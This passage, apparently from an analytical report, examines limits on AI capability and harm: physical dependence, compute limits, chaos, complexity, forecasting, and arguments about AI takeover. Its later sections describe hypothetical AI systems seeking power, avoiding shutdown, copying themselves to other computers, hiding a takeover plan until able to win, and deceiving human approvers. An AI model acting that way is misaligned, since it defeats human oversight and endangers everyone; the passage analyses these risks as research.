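AI systems also depend on people to build data centres, replace failed parts, operate the power grid and run the factories that make new chips. Binder, who expects robots to take over this work eventually, writes that the factories and machines needed to automate production don't yet exist. If everyone who does these jobs died or walked out, today's AI systems would last only as long as the equipment could run unattended.

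AI uses only a small part of the world's electricity. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10–20% of data centre use, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. An AI system could therefore keep running through a severe shortage if its operators were supplied before other users. But people would still have to maintain the power stations and lines that provided even this small supply.

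This dependence affects what a system is likely to do more than what it could do. A system with a long-term goal would have a reason to keep the electricity on and the technicians alive, at least until robots could replace them. But a person who uses AI to cause mass death may not care whether the data centres survive, and a system whose goal takes no account of its own future would have no reason to preserve them. Some harms, such as epidemics, would also continue after the system that started them had shut down.

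An AI system's dependence on people reduces the worst harm it could cause only if causing that harm requires the system to keep running for a long time, as it would to govern a country or hold off an army. In those cases, people can cut the power or stop making repairs. Relying on people for maintenance hardly limits an attack that is over in an hour.

### Caps and delays

A cap is a level of harm that a system can't exceed however long it has, while a delay only changes when the harm becomes possible. People can build more robots, so the scarcity of robots is a delay, though it looks like a cap in any model that holds the physical input fixed. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, doubling the physical input doubles the ceiling.

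Binder estimates how quickly the physical input could grow. He assumes no new science or superintelligence, only an AI that can do all human cognitive work and therefore operate machines. He uses the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast such an economy could expand if it reinvested its output in more machines, including robot workers. Physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time, and ten doublings would multiply it by about a thousand.

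Binder expects a slower start, with overall production taking several years to double because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two years to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

The estimate depends heavily on whether AI could run all this machinery. Binder argues that control has been the missing part. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. In a comment on Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language version of the paper, a reader similarly objects that better AI would speed up the physical sector too if a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding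 robots back. Intelligence would then increase P as well as I. If the two rose in proportion, the formula would have no ceiling.

Industry tables describe factories that people run, so they show how much steel and electricity a growing economy would need, but not whether robots could do the work, such as repairing a leaking pipe in a cramped basement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats a standard result in growth economics, that rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag behind. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, assuming the workers can retrain and move. Even with that limit on growth, a world with twenty times as much industry could make twenty times as many weapons, so a bottleneck that holds back the economy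 may do little to limit harm.

Energy may slow the expansion further. One commenter on *The industrial explosion*, an article on the same subject, thinks the energy requirements of solar-powered factories make the shortest possible doubling time considerably longer than the article suggests. Binder estimates that the doubling time would be closer to two years than one in an economy that avoids fossil fuels, but neither point sets a cap on the expansion.

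Improving the AI itself also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates ceilings on capability from limits on how quickly it can rise. When AI systems help build their successors, each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, while improving how developers train models takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these times can shrink to zero. Progress might speed up for a while, then grow at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off.

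A shortage of computing power could also slow these rounds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. In the version of its model that accounts for the growing size of experiments, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so a million extra AI researchers would achieve very little without more chips. This result depends heavily on how the model treats experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour and training data as possible bottlenecks. All of these inputs can grow, so shortages would slow gains in capability but not necessarily stop them.

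A physical delay can cap the harm an AI system could cause if defenders act before the delay ends. If an attack needs a new factory that takes a year to build, and inspectors would find and stop the construction within a month, the attack isn't achievable. The protection depends on monitoring, so there is none if nobody is looking for the factory, and it weakens as construction gets faster.

### How far off the ultimate limits are

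Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has estimated how far AI could improve before it reaches physical limits. The group measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing power a developer would need to get the same results with today's methods. It considers three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, and manufactures more chips with the help of robots.

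| Feedback loop | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^12 times, possibly more |
| Better chip technology | about 10^6 times |
| More chip production | about 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth, 10^14 with all the energy the Sun gives off |

These factors multiply. Software alone gives a trillionfold increase (10^12), and software with better chips gives 10^18. All three loops together give 10^23 on Earth, or 10^32 with the Sun's entire energy output.

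The software figure starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, which suggests room for a 100,000-fold gain before training matches a person's efficiency. It then added another four to ten powers of ten, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have produced the best way to learn. The resulting range is 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12.

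For chips, the calculation uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule. The limit would allow about 3 × 10^19, but the current kind of chip can improve only 200-fold. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go beyond the limit, though nobody knows whether they are practical at scale.

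The production figure is based on the assumptions that AI's share of the world's electricity rises a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth raises the total supply about 3,000-fold. Collecting all of the Sun's energy would multiply the supply by another billion.

Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the conclusions. The software estimate is the weakest, since it equates an operation in GPT-6 with one in a human brain, and the top of its range is a million times the bottom. Even if the midpoint is a million times too high, software could still improve a millionfold on existing chips. The estimates also leave out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought notes that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

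The limits on computing are therefore unlikely to determine how bad the worst case gets. If physical inputs stay fixed and Kording and Marinescu's baseline is right, a thousandfold rise in intelligence brings output to 94% of its ceiling, so further gains in intelligence would add little. If AI can expand its physical inputs or take over existing ones, everyone could die while computing was still far below its limits.

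How soon capability could reach these limits depends on how much delays slow each doubling. A trillionfold increase in effective compute is about 40 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling every six months, or a little over three years at one a month. But effective compute measures what goes into a system, and a trillion times as much of it need not make the system a trillion times better at anything.

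## Returns to intelligence and the limits of prediction

Some people doubt that superintelligence would be very powerful because they think intelligence has diminishing returns, so that each further gain has less effect in the real world. Whether it does depends partly on how a system's decisions combine. Suppose a system makes 1,000 separate decisions, and each mistake costs $1,000. Raising its accuracy from 90% to 99% saves $90,000, but raising it again to 99.9% saves only $9,000 more, because the number of mistakes falls only from ten to one. If the decisions instead form a chain in which every one must be right, as in the chain model described earlier, each of these improvements makes the longest achievable chain about ten times longer.

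The case for diminishing returns also rests on claims about the world: that some events are unpredictable, that some problems take too much computing to solve, and that some facts can be learned only through experiments.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they change the outcome. The weather is the standard example. An initial error δ that grows at rate λ reaches δe^(λt) after time t, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest anyone can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

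T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3 degrees can predict the temperature about 9.8 days ahead. Measuring ten times more precisely adds 6.6 days, a hundred times more precisely adds 13.3 days, and a million times more precisely adds only 40 days.

Intelligence alone may not achieve even this, because δ depends on the instruments. A cleverer forecaster can extract more information from the same thermometer readings, but only what the readings contain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today. Nobody has a reliable value of λ for elections, wars or markets, so the formula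 is only an analogy in those cases.

Much harm doesn't require long-range prediction. An arsonist doesn't need to know which houses will burn, and someone who releases a pathogen doesn't need to know who will catch it. Chaos mainly protects against plans that depend on a long series of particular events, such as a plot that works only if a certain minister resigns in a certain week next year.

A system that can keep intervening may not need a forecast. Someone balancing a broomstick on their palm, for example, can keep it upright by repeatedly correcting its tilt. If an error of 1 millimetre doubled every second, it would exceed a kilometre after 20 seconds, but bringing it back to 1 millimetre every second would keep it from ever exceeding 2 millimetres. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict stable processes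 and control unstable ones. Control requires frequent measurements and strong enough actuators, so it depends on access as well as intelligence.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

Computational complexity theory is the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different trips and twenty allow about 6 × 10^16, so checking every trip soon becomes infeasible.

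The table shows how much extra computing power helps a system that can now solve problems of size 100.

| Work grows in proportion to | Largest size with 1,000 times the computing | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 110 | 120 |

Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a runaway rise in machine intelligence. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 divided by 2). Gwern replied that the AI could get an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. Naam's model also holds computing power fixed, while a real system might obtain more.

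Gwern's main objection is that results about complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and most practical problems don't require exact answers or involve the worst case. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. The theory also ignores constant factors. Two programs whose work grows as n² count as equally complex even if one runs a million times faster, but the faster one can handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time.

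People can also make the problem easier by changing it. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines painted on the floor. Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve, but Gwern lists many ways the US National Security Agency got around them, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. The agency planted bugs in computers it had intercepted in the post, tapped cables between data centres, and stole keys.

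Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses computational complexity to argue against runaway intelligence. He accepts that practical shortcuts often work, but adds that they have limits too, and that even a superhuman system couldn't find good approximate solutions to some problems. These limits are a good reason to trust strong encryption when the keys are safe. They limit the maximum achievable harm only if every route to that harm requires solving such a problem, because an attacker can choose the easiest route.

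Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no AI could find and remove every potential obstacle to its goal, because there are too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess.

But chess programs beat the best humans without examining all those sequences, and an attacker has to deal only with the obstacles that come up. Heylighen recognises that language models avoid the explosion of possible sequences by choosing plausible next steps, which they learn from human writing. He thinks they absorb human values in the process and so wouldn't choose monstrous steps towards an innocent goal. That argument is about what a system is likely to do, and it is less reassuring when a terrorist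 or criminal supplies the goal, a danger Heylighen also discusses.

### Knowledge that only experiments can supply

Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five factors that would still limit what they could do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can start.
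- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to untangle.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in sequence, each lasting two weeks, with four weeks of thinking before each one. The project would take 120 weeks. Even instant thinking would only cut this to 40 weeks, because the experiments would still take that long.

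Better judgement can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 equally likely ingredients makes a reaction work, and a single test can check any group of them. Testing one ingredient at a time takes about 512 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining ingredients each time takes ten. Greater intelligence can't lower that average further, because each yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information and identifying the ingredient takes ten bits.

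Amodei thinks biology is far from the point where more intelligence stops helping. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. The delay shows that useful knowledge can go unused for decades, though it doesn't establish the tenfold figure. Amodei also expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with faster laboratory methods.

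Heylighen is more pessimistic. Language models learned from knowledge that billions of people had gathered over millennia, and he argues that most of this material is now used up. He also argues, correctly, that an AI system can't learn new facts about the world just by rewriting its own software. But a system with enough access could order experiments, operate instruments, or pay people to collect data, so his argument is strongest for a system that improves itself in isolation.

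These limits constrain some harms more than others. Amodei sets aside AI that breaks laws or hurts people to get around human constraints, because he is describing beneficial uses. An attacker doesn't need a clinical trial to show that a substance is safe. Like the physical limits, the need for experiments protects mainly against new weapons, especially if defenders notice the testing.

### Why capable models have had gradual effects

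In 2026, several writers asked why AI had changed daily life so little. The economics writer Noah Smith describes the debate in an essay that Asia Times republished. AI had recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, but Smith saw no major disruption to employment and only fairly strong productivity growth.

Ruxandra Teslo, one of the writers he quotes, blames bottlenecks such as governance. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI, suggests that intelligence itself has an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where each correction matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He thinks smart people are already fairly close to the bound and can use tools to get many of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory.

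Both explanations predict gradual economic effects, so observing those effects doesn't show which explanation is right. The effects are also weak evidence about the worst case, because productivity across an economy rises only when many firms change how they work, while a serious attack may need just one capable user.

Smith thinks AI could have large effects even if Chollet is right about individual intelligence. People can make more copies of a model, and those copies can process far more data than a human team. He also speculates that some phenomena follow patterns that are too complex for a person to understand but that AI could use, as it does with language. If so, some events that now look random may be predictable.

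Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that human forecasters are already nearly as accurate as chance allows.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in early 2026. It combined the best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' into another, then scored the two against each other, with zero meaning equal performance. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still had higher total scores than every individual bot.

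Results from open competitions are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in one Metaculus Cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third. The cup had only about fifty questions, so luck could easily have changed the order. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Cup, but it also came 33rd among the 54 participants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

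The prediction has held so far, but the bots closed most of the gap in less than a year. Bots and humans should get similar scores if both are near the limit of prediction, but also if the bots are still improving and about to overtake humans. Later tournaments can distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the bots keep improving or level off.

### Contests, control and luck

Even if a large increase in intelligence yields only a small advantage, that advantage can decide a contest. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins a 101-game match about 84% of the time and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9% of the time.

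Gwern gives an example from chess, where Elo ratings measure playing strength. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882, and the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game, which gives Komodo a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Draws would change the exact figure, but Komodo would still be the overwhelming favourite.

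The choice of scale affects whether the returns seem to diminish. Komodo's rating is 17% higher than Carlsen's, but under the Elo formula that difference gives Komodo odds of about 15 to 1. Ord points out that progress in chess looks linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone claiming diminishing returns should therefore specify which effect they are measuring.

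Forecasting can work the same way. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 1,000 independent events has a 60% chance of happening, while everyone else thinks the chance is 50%. The forecaster will still be wrong about 40% of the time, but betting $1 at even odds on every event gives an expected profit of $200 with almost no risk of an overall loss.

By contrast, a superintelligence couldn't make its ticket in a fair lottery more likely to win. If players choose six numbers from 49, each ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of matching all six, no matter who chose its numbers. A superintelligence could avoid popular combinations, so that if it won, it would share the prize with fewer people. If it could break into the computer that draws the numbers, however, it could choose the winner without predicting anything.

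Skill matters more than luck in hacking, because attackers can learn from failures and choose where to try next. Luck matters more in an attack that depends on the day's wind. Superior intelligence doesn't guarantee success in either case. Even the best chess player, left with only a king, loses to a competent amateur who has a king and queen, and nobody can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. An attacker's advantage also depends on how capable the defenders are, so defenders with equally good AI might cancel out much of the attacker's gain.

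Gwern cites human history as evidence that intelligence can have enormous effects despite diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before, yet humans have reshaped the planet. The comparison exaggerates what one mind can do, since people did this in large groups, using knowledge built up over generations. But AI systems can also work in large numbers and start with much of that knowledge.

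### Where self-improvement might stop

Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. Walsh gives the example of a system whose intelligence starts at 1 and whose gain halves with each generation (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), so it never reaches 2. If the gains are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the system eventually passes every level, although reaching 10 takes more than 12,000 generations. After three generations, the two systems would be at 1.88 and 2.08, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early measurements.

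Ord points out that returns over a limited period can't establish whether growth will eventually explode, but he expects real systems to meet finite limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unbalanced game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. Progress could also stop much earlier because of the available energy, chip type, algorithm design, gaps in the training data, or flaws in the AI that began the process.

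Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and the resulting AI would not necessarily be omniscient or perfectly rational. But a ceiling well below perfection could still be far above human ability, and Ord does not show that it would be at a safe level.

Ord also warns that self-improvement could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, developers would make a decade's progress every year, even if the underlying trend kept its shape. Safety research and public institutions might not speed up as much. Each new model could also be a larger advance on the last, which would give people fewer chances to learn from the harm that intermediate systems cause.

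## Arguments about takeover by human-level and superhuman AI

In an AI takeover, AI systems, or a few people using them, would gain lasting control over everyone else. In the worst case, the takeover would also kill everyone. Several writers argue that a takeover becomes achievable once AI is capable enough, but they disagree about how capable it would have to be. Some critics think capability would never be enough unless people also gave the systems power.

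Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe three ways that AI systems could acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe. The systems could be far more capable than people, they could be hugely numerous, or people could hand them power because they are useful.

The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is that money, computing power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues cite the reply that developers and training data will constrain which goals future systems have. Whether systems would seek power affects how likely a takeover is, but it matters less for the maximum achievable harm, because a person could also order an obedient system to seize power.

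### Hundreds of millions of human-level workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the systems try to do this together, and asks whether they would succeed.

His estimate of their number relies on training a model being far more expensive than running it. If training takes C operations, and one copy needs r operations per second to work at human speed, the same amount of computing could run one copy for C/r seconds. Karnofsky took C = 10^30 and r = 10^14, using ranges from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

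10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people.

The estimate is only as reliable as its two inputs, the compute used for training and the compute needed to run each copy. With 10^29 operations for training, the figure Forethought assumed for GPT-6, the number of copies falls to 32 million. If each copy also needs ten times as much compute to run, it falls to 3 million. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central estimates imply a much larger training run than he assumed, and so would give more copies.

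His argument for a takeover adds several premises to this arithmetic:

1. Each copy can do roughly what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer.
2. The copies earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so their number grows into the billions.
3. They cooperate against people, who don't stop them in time.
4. They obtain enough property, machines and human allies to survive attempts to shut them down, and then to overpower the world's armed forces.

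If all of these conditions hold, humanity loses. In this argument, the agents need only be roughly human-level, but they have to be good at everything the operation requires. METR's repeated runs suggest that adding copies doesn't make up for an ability they all lack. A small improvement that supplies the last missing ability could therefore make a huge population of agents useful all at once.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that the number of copies would grow, since 6% of the world's workforce could hardly defeat the other 94% by numbers alone. Going from 317 million copies to 5 billion takes four doublings. If the cost of running a copy halved every six months, roughly as the price of a given AI task has done, the four doublings would take two years with no extra spending. But the new copies would still need factories, vehicles and weapons to win a war. Karnofsky compares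 them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. Such people could clearly do a lot of damage, but the comparison doesn't show that they could conquer the Earth.

Karnofsky says only that the systems would have many ways to cooperate, such as emailing each other. He expects them to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolution often do. A takeover plan is harder to keep secret when more systems know about it. If each of 300 million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of telling someone about the plan, about 300 of them would. But copies of one model aren't independent, so none might, or a large fraction might.

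The systems also need access. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies provide it because it is profitable to run huge numbers of AI workers and let them make decisions or operate robots and weapons. If people instead run only a few systems, he worries that one could copy itself onto some of the world's many other computers.

Killing everyone is also a very different task from ruling over them. Human allies could supply much of what an AI needs to rule, under threat or in exchange for favours, but they would have far less reason to help an AI that wanted everyone dead. Karnofsky's argument is therefore more convincing for a takeover that relies on human allies than for one that leads quickly to extinction.

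### Methods that nobody can foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the quality of a superintelligence's thinking. According to Lawfare's review, they compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern army. The cavalry's officers couldn't have listed the weapons that would kill them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think we couldn't list the weapons a superintelligence would use against us.

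*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, gives some reasons to expect such a large gap. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, completing a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. The supplement presents this as something physics allows, and leaves open how many operations a simulated neuron would need.

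The supplement also claims that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough, because human groups have often used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. The laws of physics allow many ways of gaining power that people haven't thought of.
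2. A superintelligence would find some of these and be able to carry them out.
3. People can't prepare a defence against a method they haven't imagined.
4. So a superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity would succeed, even though nobody can say how.

One can reasonably predict a winner without predicting the moves. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, because such programs have won many games from the same starting position. There is no similar record of superintelligences fighting humanity, and a player in a bad enough position will lose however well they play.

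A prediction of this kind also depends on how many methods there are and how likely each is to work. If there are 20 methods that nobody has thought of, and each independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 18%. If all 20 need the same scarce machine, they aren't independent, and taking away the machine would stop them all. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives no way to estimate these numbers, so it supports serious concern better than it supports near-certainty.

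The historical comparisons show that a gap in power can have terrible results. They are weak evidence of how quickly a gap in intelligence produces a gap in power, because both sides had the same kind of brain. A modern army would beat an 1825 cavalry regiment because it has tanks and aircraft, which took two centuries of industry to develop. A single modern engineer who arrived in 1825 with no tools would probably lose to the regiment. The conquistadors had local allies, and epidemics killed many of their opponents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) uses the example of the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers with better technology and organisation devastated small, dispersed Aboriginal communities.

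If the argument is roughly right, blocking every known method of attack wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. The most helpful precautions, such as limiting its access or not building it, are those that also work against unknown methods. But the argument doesn't show how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. It applies somewhat to a system slightly better than the best human experts and more strongly to one far beyond them, with no obvious threshold.

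Researchers could use weaker AI systems to test part of the takeover argument, the claim that unforeseen methods become more important as capability grows. Before a system attacks a test network, defenders could write down every method they expect. The claim would gain support if the share of successful attacks that use unlisted methods rises with each new model.

### The country of geniuses

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers AI systems that are both numerous and superhuman. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and can think and act ten times as fast as anyone else. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported Amodei's view that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in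 a century.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei strongly believes such AI will exist within a year or two. In the essay itself, Amodei is more cautious and acknowledges that it could take much longer.

Amodei thinks the country of AIs would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing if it chose to, though he doesn't think it necessarily would. He worries separately that a dictator or a company could control the AIs and use them to seize power. This would probably take less AI capability than a takeover by the AIs alone, because the people in charge could supply soldiers, money and legal authority from the start.

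Amodei's figure of 50 million geniuses is an estimate of what developers could run. He expects them to have enough chips for the millions of fast copies that his earlier essay describes, and five million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. He doesn't calculate how many geniuses a takeover would need or claim that the danger begins at 50 million.

A much smaller group might be almost as dangerous. Fifty million geniuses working at ten times human speed would do 500 million years of expert thinking each year. If a weapons programme needed 100,000 years of expert thinking, and the work could be divided perfectly, they would finish the thinking in under two hours. A group one thousandth of the size would take about ten weeks. If both groups then needed a year to build and test the weapon, the smaller one would finish only about ten weeks later.

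In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that there is no threshold of capability that will lead to sudden impacts. The arbitrary number in Amodei's image of a country of geniuses isn't evidence for that view, since a threshold can exist even if no one knows where it is. But because the number is arbitrary, governments can't use the image to decide when to act. They would need to know what particular attacks require, and some attacks may become achievable long before the country of geniuses exists.

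### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in an essay with the same title as the newsletter. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the word "intelligence" has confused the debate and their proposal to replace it with "capability", meaning what a system can do, and "power", meaning its ability to change the world around it.

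Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans became powerful mainly by using tools, and much less through raw intelligence. A very capable AI therefore has little power until people connect it to tools, money and machines, which they can refuse to do. A bank, for instance, could let an AI system recommend loans but require an employee to approve each one. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of human work. They also think AI spreads into safety-critical work decades after it becomes able to do it.

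In terms of H(capability, access, defences), they claim that society can hold down access while capability rises. This is a good answer to the assumption that harm must rise in proportion to capability. But it limits the worst case only if people can keep access down, and a capable enough system might get around the restrictions, for instance by deceiving the employee who approves the loans.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome, meaning that things are roughly as likely to turn out better as worse. They could be right about the median even if a takeover remained achievable in an unlikely case.

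The most serious problem is that people may choose to give AI power. Bales and colleagues point out that competition between companies and between governments encourages haste, and give the example of armies handing control of drones to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that someone whose rivals are using superintelligence may have to use it too or lose.

An example shows why good intentions might not be enough to keep people in charge. Two firms each earn $10 million a year if both keep people in charge of their decisions. If only one lets AI decide, it earns $15 million and the other earns $2 million. If both do, each earns $8 million, because neither has an advantage and both pay for accidents. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by letting AI decide, so both do it and earn less than if both had kept people in charge.

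With a $7 million fine for letting AI decide, each firm would make more money by keeping people in charge, whatever the other firm did. Competitors can therefore withhold power from AI if someone can enforce the same rule on all of them. Governments already enforce such rules on companies in many industries, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) against extraordinary state intervention. It is much less clear who would enforce such a rule on two rival armies.

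*AI is not normal technology* objects that even if Narayanan and Kapoor are completely right that AI will spread slowly, that doesn't tell us what the world will look like in 50 years. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what would be left for human brains to do. If executives formally stay in charge but approve nearly everything the AI recommends, they will have given away much of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep.

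### Decisive strategic advantage

All of these arguments depend on how capable the AI system is relative to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough that it would let its holder dominate all rivals.

Economists sometimes model a contest with the formula

P = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

where P is the attacker's chance of winning, A and D are the strengths of the attacker and the defenders, and m measures how much a lead matters. Multiplying both strengths by ten leaves P unchanged. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning for two values of m.

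| Attacker's strength compared with the defenders' | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 3% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 67% | 97% |
| Four times | 80% | 99.9% |

If m is large, a modest change in relative strength turns almost certain defeat into almost certain victory. If the prize is control of the world, the worst achievable harm jumps when the attacker's chance of winning becomes large enough to take seriously. This point depends on the attacker's strength relative to its opponents, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed score on a capability test. A system that could take over the world of 2026 might fail against the defences of 2036, and a less capable system might succeed if nobody else had anything like it.

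Strength here includes factories, weapons and allies as well as AI. A laboratory with the best model but no army might still be weak, unless the model could build an army or take control of someone else's.

Faster progress can turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose one developer is three months ahead and strength rises in proportion to AI capability. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 1.7 times as strong as the runner-up. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 8 times as strong, and if it doubles every half-month, 64 times. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore worry more about decisive advantages, although diminishing returns could shrink the gap again.

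An attacker's chance of winning also depends on whether its rivals work together. Suppose an attacker has a strength of 4 and faces ten defenders with a strength of 1 each, with m = 5. The attacker has a 1% chance of beating all ten together. If it can fight them one at a time without losing strength, that chance rises to 99%. Rivals who expect a takeover attempt may act early. Mowshowitz thinks countries might take preventive action, including war, against someone who is about to build a superintelligence. Early action could prevent a takeover, but it could also cause enormous harm before any AI system was able to attempt one.

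### Defenders with their own AI

Defenders who use AI raise the capability an attacker needs to take over. If their AI does what they want and keeps up with the attacker's, the attacker may never gain a decisive advantage, however capable its own AI becomes.

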